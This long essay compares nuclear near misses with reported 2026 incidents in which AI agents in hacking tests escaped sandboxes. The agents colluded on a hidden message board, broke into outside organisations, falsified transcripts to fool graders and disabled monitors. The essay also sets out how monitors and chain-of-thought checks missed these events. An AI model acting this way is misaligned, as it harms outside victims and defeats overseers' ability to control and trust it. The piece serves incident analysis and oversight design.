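Another story from the same crisis has much less support. John Bordne served in an American missile unit on Okinawa, where his crew was responsible for four nuclear-armed Mace cruise missiles. In 2015 he said that on 28 October 1962 the crew had received a launch order. Aaron Tovish published Bordne's account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bordne said that the codes in the order matched those the crew held, so it appeared genuine.

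According to Bordne, the senior officer, Captain William Bassett, became suspicious because American forces weren't at their highest level of alert, as they should have been before a launch, and most of the missiles in the launch order had targets outside the Soviet Union. Bassett delayed and asked for confirmation. When an officer at another launch site wanted to go ahead, Bassett sent armed men to stop him. A new message then cancelled the order.

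Bassett had died in 2011, so nobody could ask him. A second veteran, who didn't want his name published, gave a similar account to Kyodo, a Japanese news agency. But in December 2015, other men who had served with the missiles on Okinawa told *Stars and Stripes*, an American military newspaper, that the incident hadn't happened.

An order like this should have left traces. Several crews would have received it, headquarters would have had to find out who sent it, and people would likely remember an armed stand-off between launch officers. Secrecy could explain why no document has come out, but it is a weaker explanation for why men from the same units deny the story. But a veteran who was off duty or at another site might not have known about the order, in which case his denial would prove little.

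A record of the message or of a later inquiry would be decisive evidence. Until one appears, historians should treat the Okinawa story as an allegation and leave it out of any count of near misses. If true, it would be among the most serious cases known, because the order would have passed the checks meant to stop a false order.

### Petrov and Able Archer

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the Serpukhov-15 warning centre, decided it was a false alarm. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The public learned of this in the 1990s from the memoirs of Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces.

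The Conversation gives a common version, in which Petrov broke the rules by not telling his superiors and so prevented a panicked retaliation. But Petrov told interviewers that he had reported the warning by telephone and described it as false. He also had no power to launch anything, so his judgement, though valuable, may not have been the last safeguard. Commanders above him would have had to believe the warning, and ground radars should have shown within minutes that no missiles were coming. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, notes that the details are disputed, but that the Soviets may have been reluctant to trust the warning because they thought an attack unlikely.

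Two months later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. Many books and articles claim that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and nearly struck first. The story began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. He said that KGB headquarters had sent alarmed telegrams during the exercise. A book on Soviet defectors made his account public in 1988.

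American evidence seemed to support him. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an intelligence officer with the US Air Force in Europe, had seen Soviet-bloc forces go on higher alert during the exercise and had advised against raising the American alert. When he retired in 1989, he complained that intelligence agencies had ignored the danger. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board investigated and concluded in 1990 that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, the National Security Archive obtained the report in 2015 after a 12-year fight.

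In his 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles argues that Able Archer caused no such crisis. He points out that the four main published sources for the near miss are all versions of Gordievsky's recollections. Gordievsky smuggled out documents about RYaN, a Soviet-bloc intelligence project to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, but none of them connects RYaN with Able Archer. Files from the former Soviet bloc show that RYaN was still an early research project in 1983, so Soviet leaders were unlikely to start a war based on its findings. NATO held similar exercises every year, and Soviet-bloc observers knew what to expect. Soviet officials who wrote about the period in their memoirs considered the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September much more dangerous, and didn't mention Able Archer.

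The board interviewed no Soviet officials. It relied mainly on a defector, who supplied some documents such as KGB directives, and on other secret intelligence. Its report is better evidence of what some Americans believed in 1990 than of what Soviet leaders had believed in 1983. The board was more cautious than many who later quoted it, and wrote that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge". Releasing a secret report can make a story seem proven even when the report partly depends on the same witness as earlier accounts. Torigian calls this a warning about using American archives alone to understand other countries.

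Miles has the stronger case that Soviet leaders did not consider striking first, because nobody has produced a Soviet document showing that they did. But he has not refuted the evidence that Soviet forces made preparations. In 2021, after his article came out, the State Department's historical series published a letter in which Perroots described Soviet air units preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Commanders may have ordered this as a precaution or for training, without expecting an attack. The preparations could still have been dangerous if American commanders had responded with an alert of their own. The KGB and military files that might explain the preparations remain closed.

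Smaller corrections continue. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, used a US Air Force report to correct another historian's dates for the exercise.

### Lists with missing and unsound entries

Published lists of close calls contain errors and omissions. Lewis and colleagues include Able Archer among their thirteen cases, though it may not have been a near miss for nuclear war, and attribute the November 1979 alarm to an exercise tape. They leave out the false warnings of June 1978 and October 1979.

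These errors are probably systematic. Writers repeat stories about one man saving the world more often than accounts of a seven-minute conference call about a radar fault. Lists are therefore likely to include too many dramatic escapes and too few warnings that an early check stopped, which would make the safeguards look worse than they were. Secrecy may have the opposite effect, because governments have the strongest reasons to hide the most serious events.

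Removing a doubtful case changes the estimate little. In the earlier example of weak and strong safeguards, dropping Able Archer from the thirteen cases raises the probability of a weak safeguard only from about 20% to about 22%. The estimate depends much more on what was left to prevent a launch in each case.

The American warning records from 1979 and 1980 come closer to showing this, because they cover routine events as well as serious alarms. According to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, officers held more than 3,000 of the lowest-level conference calls about possible missile launches in those two years. They moved up to the more serious threat assessment call at least four times, on 3 October and 9 November 1979 and on 14 March and 3 June 1980. They never held the highest-level call, which would have brought in the president. These numbers suggest that the early checks stopped nearly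 every alarm from going further, although they leave out the computer faults that NORAD didn't record.

A more useful list would give the evidence for each case and the safeguards that remained, and would keep allegations separate. For the October 1979 warning, it would cite a contemporary memo and note that at least one more level of checking remained before the president. For B-59, it would cite several witnesses who disagree about what stopped the captain. Okinawa would stay among the allegations.

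## AI failures found weeks or months later in stored records

Historians have waited decades for records of nuclear near misses, and some false warnings left no record at all. AI developers, by contrast, can automatically store a transcript of each run, including what the model read and wrote, the tools it used and often its written reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used such records to discover that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. They made these discoveries between about a week and about seven months after the break-ins.

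These break-ins did real harm, but they may also have been near misses of something worse, since agents with the same access could have destroyed data or shut down services. At OpenAI, the break-in followed two months of smaller events that staff had partly noticed.

### The message board at OpenAI

Before releasing its models, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests how well they can hack. The tests run in a sandbox, which is supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI switches off some safeguards to see everything the models can do. Agents in the sandbox could still fetch software from an internal store that many of them shared, and the trouble began there, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

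On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the store's software to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it.

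On 26 June, agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym took administrator control of the store. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

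The agents carried on until the store crashed late on 4 July. This time responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the store offline, rebuilt it, fixed the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

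Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and set up a new message board that day. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

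Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight weeks after its staff had first seen the message board.

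### Why three warnings weren't enough

People at OpenAI noticed what the agents were doing in May, June and July, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests recognised what it could lead to. Staff had set the agents a hacking task in ExploitGym, so the June alert may have been easier to dismiss as a sign that the test was working as intended. NASA's managers had similarly treated foam strikes as an ordinary part of flying the shuttle.

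The July repairs fixed the software flaw but not the reason agents had looked for it, which was that many of them had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. When the tests restarted, agents with impossible tasks looked for another way out and found one within about a day. Similarly, fixing the relief valve at the Davis-Besse reactor would not have stopped operators from misreading the water level.

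The delay may also have changed the models. The agents that set up the July message board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. When OpenAI searched the records of one of its training runs, it found that agents had become much more likely to share information they weren't supposed to. OpenAI thinks that training rewarded them for this, which probably made them more likely to set up a message board during the test. An AI developer that overlooks a near miss during training may therefore end up with a model that is more likely to repeat it, whereas a reactor usually stays as dangerous as it was when its operator overlooks one.

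One event that July was a near miss in the strict sense. Agents replaced a trusted piece of software in the store with their own version. If one of OpenAI's test machines had started up and fetched that software, it would have run the agents' version automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. Its account mentions no safeguard that would have prevented a machine from doing so, so the company was probably lucky.

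OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says the monitoring it has since introduced, which checks agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim when it already knew what the monitoring needed to find. Faster alerts alone wouldn't have been enough, because staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

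Hindsight may make that decision look more careless than it was. To judge it fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff had correctly dismissed, and OpenAI doesn't give a figure. But the responders had more than a vague alarm, because they had already identified the message board when they advised against stopping the test.

### What outside reviewers could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, concentrating on 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover the earlier events in training or OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

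OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the missed warnings. The account is somewhat credible, because a company would be unlikely to invent an alert that its own staff had dismissed. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI missed or left out other warnings.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of setting up the message board, but wrongly assumed that the scoring system would also read their transcripts to check how they had got the answers. The reviewers think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

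What OpenAI should fix depends on the agents' motive. If they only wanted answers, hiding the answers better might have been enough. If they wanted to deceive whoever checked their work, they also had reason to tamper with the records. The reviewers found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The reviewers' explanation, that the agents wanted to deceive, seems stronger because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them.

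The reviewers acknowledge several weaknesses in the review. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The reviewers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

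OpenAI deserves credit for how it handled the review. It had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the reviewers back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

### Anthropic searches its old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records for similar events that people had missed at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this retrospective review. The review began on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found signs of trouble on the first day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

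All three happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses the hacking abilities of AI models. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database of several hundred records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, including one at a security company. The model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last run, an internal research model searched about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded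 that the company was real.

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published that August, Anthropic explains that it had spent the spring strengthening its security but had overlooked its tests, especially those run by other companies. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated checks afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

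Random sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. The three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random tenth of the runs, it would have had about a 53% chance of missing all six (0.9⁶). But the evidence was clear to anyone who opened the right transcript. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real.

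Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The code library's security system had removed the malicious software, but apparently nobody had traced it back to Anthropic. Anthropic therefore didn't know at the time that its model had triggered a safeguard, just as the helicopter crews near Reagan National never heard the alerts they had set off.

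### The incident that the first search missed

The July search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic staff came across the missing transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, which was going to review the first three incidents. In September, Anthropic disclosed that the transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

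SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally made its target unreachable during a test, which left it with an impossible task. It tried to quit eight times, but the test gave it no way to quit. It then found another organisation's machine online, broke into it and viewed one person's personal information. Anyone watching could have seen from the attempts to quit that something was wrong. They would also have had time to step in, because the runs in the four incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

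Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The table shows where the process of learning broke down in each case.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer understood it | What had failed |
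|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents set up a message board | From 12 May | 20 July | Staff noticed it, but those in charge of the response didn't learn about it or see its importance |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during the test |
| Three Claude models broke into three organisations | April or later | 24 July | Nobody noticed during the runs or read the right transcripts afterwards |
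| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation | January | August | Nobody noticed, and the first search missed the transcripts |

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic said the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and in its written reasoning it often described the real systems it reached as part of the simulation.

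By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also revealed that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the real company's records, a detail missing from its July account.

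Some of the new evidence came from rerunning the events with small changes, which investigators can't do with most accidents. Anthropic could restart a model from a chosen point in its transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence available to the model, and see what it did next.

The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real. In July, Anthropic gave this as one reason for cautious optimism about newer models, though it warned against drawing strong conclusions from three incidents. But when Anthropic reran the model from different points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop had been at least partly luck. This is an example of outcome bias, because a single good result had made the model look safer than it was.

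Mythos 5 behaved worse. As Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted more readily that it might cause harm but still attacked them, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have been a safeguard in that case. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't shown that any of its models would behave this badly.

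Some outsiders put more weight on the faulty tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent failures by models. That explains how the models reached the internet and why four incidents could go unnoticed, but not why Mythos 5 kept attacking after Anthropic had given it more reason to think its targets were real. Anthropic's later explanation is more convincing because it covers both the faulty tests and Mythos 5's behaviour, and because it is less favourable to the company than its first.

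### One supplier, several developers

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and within two weeks other developers had acknowledged similar cases. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed in early August that Irregular was involved in an incident with one of its models. OpenAI also acknowledged an incident in one of Irregular's tests, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Its model had reached the internet and compromised a website with the same name as the fictional target. Opus 4.7 made the same mistake, so the two models may have been attempting the same exercise.

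Irregular said the cases at all three companies came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". If any of the three had read its transcripts sooner, it could have warned Irregular, which could then have corrected the tests for everyone. In 1974, TWA's crews could have learned from United's near miss at Dulles, but no system existed for passing on the warning. In the AI cases, there was no warning to pass on because nobody had noticed the first incident.

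After OpenAI published its findings, METR searched its own tests of AI models too. By the end of August, METR (2026) had found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone during them. But Irregular wouldn't tell Martin whether the problem had affected any of its other clients, and said only that there were "no current open issues". Anthropic found the January incident, in another of Irregular's tests, later that month. Other clients of Irregular may have had similar incidents, and any organisations their models attacked may not know.

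### The near misses left out of the searches

The companies looked mainly for serious harm. Anthropic says its search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", but there may have been less serious ones. For example, it would be a near miss if Claude reached the internet and tried to break into a real company, but failed because the company had a strong password. Like a successful break-in, this would show that the sandbox had failed and that the model would attack a real company.

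When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found several errors in how it had set up its sandboxes. Models had made use of these errors, but Anthropic says none of them led to a break-in elsewhere. It gives much less detail about these events than about the four incidents, so outsiders can't judge how close any of them came to causing outside harm.

METR published more detail about two of its own security problems. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used it to run up substantial charges. In May, attackers tried and failed to get internal data through a part of METR's system that it had accidentally exposed. METR called both events near misses and increased its spending on security. The attackers were outsiders rather than AI agents, but METR's disclosure shows that an organisation can describe a near miss publicly without waiting for a disaster.

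METR's review of Anthropic's incidents could fill some of the gaps. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks that can be extended. This access is much broader than what METR had during its six days at OpenAI and would let METR check whether the search missed anything.

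METR does not appear to have published any findings from its investigation of the hacking incidents by early November. It had published two other assessments of Anthropic by then, but neither was a substitute. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The other assessment, published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and was separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Until METR reports, the claim that there were only four serious incidents depends on Anthropic's own search, and its first search missed one.

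## What AI developers would have to log, keep and search

Anthropic was able to find its models' break-ins months later because it had kept the transcripts. A transcript can show that an agent attacked a real company, but it often doesn't show why the attack was possible, what kept it from going further, or whether anyone had seen a warning. That information is in other records, which a developer has to decide to keep before it knows which runs will matter.

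### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors are the developer's choices that stay the same from one use to the next, including the training data and methods, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors belong to a particular task, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did.

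One failure can have causes in all three groups. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The web page is a contextual factor, and scaffolding that failed to filter it is a system factor. If the agent mistook text on the page for an order from its user, that is a cognitive error.

The evidence investigators need depends on the kind of cause. Investigators need the developer's documentation, and preferably access to the system itself, to find system factors. Contextual factors show up in the task, the tool results and information about the tools. The agent's actions and written reasoning are the main evidence of cognitive errors.

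An investigator with only some of these records can easily blame the wrong cause. In one of Ezell and colleagues' examples, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding shows it only some of the error messages. Anyone who saw only the failed fix might conclude that the agent had reasoned badly.

An investigator would want at least eight kinds of record:

| Record | What it would settle |
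|---|---|
| Model version | Which other runs used the same model, and which model to rerun |
| Instructions | Whether the agent broke a rule or nobody had given it one |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent did and what evidence it had at each step |
| Network activity | Whether its actions reached real machines outside the test |
| Written reasoning | How the agent interpreted its situation, as far as it wrote this down |
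| Permissions | How much more damage it could have done |
| Monitor alerts | Whether a safeguard detected the problem, and when |
| Human decisions | Who saw the alert, what they decided and why |

The instructions matter in Anthropic's four incidents, for example, because Anthropic found that none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

Permissions matter most for deciding whether an event was a near miss, because when an agent deletes one minor folder, the transcript may look the same whether or not the agent could have deleted the whole database. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) goes further and recommends recording, for every action an agent carries out, the evidence it used, how uncertain it was and which rule authorised it. An investigator could then tell whether an agent had exceeded its authority or been given too much.

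Developers may be most tempted to leave human decisions out of their logs. OpenAI has disclosed that its on-call staff advised in June that there was no need to stop the hacking test, but it has not disclosed their reasons. A note of those reasons, written that day, would help an investigator judge the decision without relying on memories that the later attack may have changed.

### How long to keep the records

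AI developers have to keep records for longer than it can take to discover an incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's machine in January, and Anthropic didn't find the transcript until August. Other incidents may take much longer than seven months to find, because the known delays exclude incidents that nobody has found yet.

A developer also needs to keep the model. Anthropic reran its research model from different points in the transcript and learned that the model had stopped its attack partly by luck. If a developer deletes an old model and keeps only the transcripts, investigators can read what happened but can't test their explanations by rerunning the model.

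Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, requires something different.

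These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them that July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law.

The logging rules would probably not have covered the break-ins of 2026 even if they had been in force. The Act exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market, and a general-purpose agent isn't high-risk unless someone uses it for one of the listed purposes. Article 12 specifies log fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. It doesn't mention an agent's written reasoning or its permissions.

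The six-month minimum would also have been too short, because a developer that deleted its transcripts when it ended would have lost the January run in July, a month before Anthropic found it. Anthropic says it generally stores the records of benchmark tests, but doesn't say for how long. Developers could reasonably keep full records of dangerous work, such as hacking tests, for several years and delete records of routine work sooner.

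### Records that the agent can't change

Agents sometimes have a reason to alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different versions of the record. If so, it matters which version an investigator receives.

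The basic protection is to write the record outside any machine the agent controls, in a store that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. A developer can also give each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. The developer should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else, because an intruder who controlled the whole store could recalculate them all.

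Fingerprints can't show that an entry was false when the system wrote it. For that, an investigator needs a second record from an independent source. If a transcript shows an agent working only on its own machine, but the network equipment recorded traffic to an outside server, one record must be wrong or incomplete. For sensitive work, OpenAI now compares transcripts with network logs.

Records can also be missing altogether. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's agents disabled or weakened monitoring that October, and that others had launched software with monitoring switched off. A developer could look for such gaps by comparing a list of everything its computers ran with a list of the transcripts and alerts it holds. A complete list might also have helped Anthropic in July, when its search overlooked a set of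 transcripts it had.

### Why written reasoning isn't enough

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it produces while it works out what to do. This text can explain actions that other logs only record, much as a pilot's report can explain a close encounter recorded on radar. OpenAI found that its models were highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scoring system. Anthropic had a model check about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing research and found attempts to cheat in 39. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most attempts, because misbehaviour by the model being checked still tended to appear in its reasoning.

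The attack by Claude Mythos 5 shows how a model's reasoning can mislead investigators. Anthropic showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time and without the rest of the run, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the attack, the model clearly identified the evidence as real after only 1 in 100 of its actions and usually described what it found as part of a simulation. An investigator who read only its reasoning might therefore think it had seen very little evidence of real systems, even though it could recognise that evidence.

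Anthropic tested its new monitors for stored transcripts on the incidents, and they caught all of them except the Mythos 5 attack, the one that concerned Anthropic most. They missed it because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated and nobody was being harmed.

Questioning a model afterwards has similar limits. When Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at various points and asked the model about real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers. The figure rose to 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Even so, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

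Training can make the reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. Developers therefore try not to reward or punish what a model writes in its reasoning, but they can do it by accident. Anthropic found that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the reasoning, and has since added technical measures to make this less likely.

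In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) describe two abilities that could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. One is solving problems without writing out the steps, which improves as the model's basic training improves. The other is controlling what appears in the reasoning, which can increase with reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and with training on text from other models. Both are imperfect measures of monitorability, but Wang and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers should therefore keep enough other evidence to reconstruct a run without the reasoning.

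### Finding six runs in 141,006

A hypothetical detector shows why it is hard to find events as rare as the six break-ins among the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search. Suppose it flags 95% of the runs with a break-in and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

0.95 × 6 = 5.7 true flags

0.001 × 141,000 = 141 false flags

Reviewers would receive about 147 flags, of which about six would be real. The detector wrongly flags only one harmless run in a thousand, but there are so many harmless runs that most flags are false.

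The same detector would produce very different results in Anthropic's other searches. The table is based on the assumption that Anthropic found every case.

| Search | Real cases | True flags | False flags | Flags to review per real case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in 1,600 research transcripts | 39 | 37 | 2 | 1 |
| Break-ins in 141,006 test runs | 6 | 6 | 141 | 26 |
| Break-ins in 481 million transcripts | 7 | 7 | 481,000 | 72,000 |

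Human review would work well for the 141,006 runs, because one person could check every flag in less than four weeks if each took an hour. At that rate, the flags from 481 million transcripts would take about 240 years of full-time work.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, especially when most flags are false. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults in its training environments as false positives. If reviewers wrongly dismissed one in ten real break-ins, the search of 141,006 runs would find about 5.1 of the six break-ins on average, instead of 5.7.

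A second detector could check the flagged runs before a person sees them. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would cut the 481,000 false flags to about 481 and keep 95% of the true ones. But two detectors that read the same reasoning are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, Mythos 5's talk of a simulation might mislead both. A detector that used only tool calls and network logs would be a more independent check.

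Searching all the runs again with a new detector reduces the number of missed break-ins but adds false flags. The first search of the 141,006 runs would miss 0.3 of the six break-ins on average. A second, equally accurate search whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would reduce this to 0.015, but add about 141 false flags. Later searches can also use better detectors. OpenAI says hindsight has helped it find, in older records, the kinds of behaviour involved in the Hugging Face attack. Before the attack, few people would have thought to search for agents leaving each other notes. This is another reason to keep records after the first search has found nothing.

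A detector can find cases only in the transcripts that a search covers. If a search covers 80% of the relevant runs, a detector that catches 95% of the cases in those runs will find only 76% of all cases. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it left out the relevant transcript. A list of every run is therefore as important as an accurate detector.

A search for near misses would also have to include failed attempts. Suppose 60 of the 141,006 runs contained an attempt to break into a real system, successful or not. The same detector would find 57 of them and raise 141 false flags, so more than a quarter of its flags would be correct. Near misses should be more common than successful attacks, which makes them easier to search for.

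### Monitoring the agents while they work

Retrospective review can come too late to stop an attack, so both companies have promised to check agents' behaviour during the run or soon afterwards.

In August OpenAI set out to monitor all work in which a model is connected to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity, and to page them at any hour about the most severe alerts. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, a test continued after staff had found agents misusing the software store.

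In the Mythos 5 case, an alert within half an hour would have been fast enough if the monitor had recognised the model's plan, because the model settled on it more than 1,300 actions before releasing its malicious software. An alert triggered by the release itself might have come too late for some of the fifteen systems that ran the software within about an hour.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system as it stood in October. It has four stages, so that OpenAI can spend the most computing power on the most suspicious cases:

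- Simple classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
- An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use.
- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened, using the full history if it needs to.
- For sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcript with network logs and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI accepts some false alarms at the first stage to miss fewer real problems. It also sends a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers don't flag to the AI reviewer. This sample helps measure what the classifiers miss, but it can't reliably catch rare events. If the classifiers missed six dangerous runs, the sample would have only about a one-in-four chance of including any of them. OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning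 runs and its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, go straight to the reviewer.

The best evidence that the system works comes from September, when a model in training found a way onto the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. The event was real and new to the monitors, but the account comes from OpenAI, and one success doesn't show how many similar events the system missed.

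OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors on. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence because the test was run in hindsight, and nobody has published an independent check.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July, and that the two groups haven't verified the repairs OpenAI says it has made to its production safeguards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claimed that monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools. The October cases, in which monitoring was disabled or missing, are a good reason for someone outside the company to test that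 claim.

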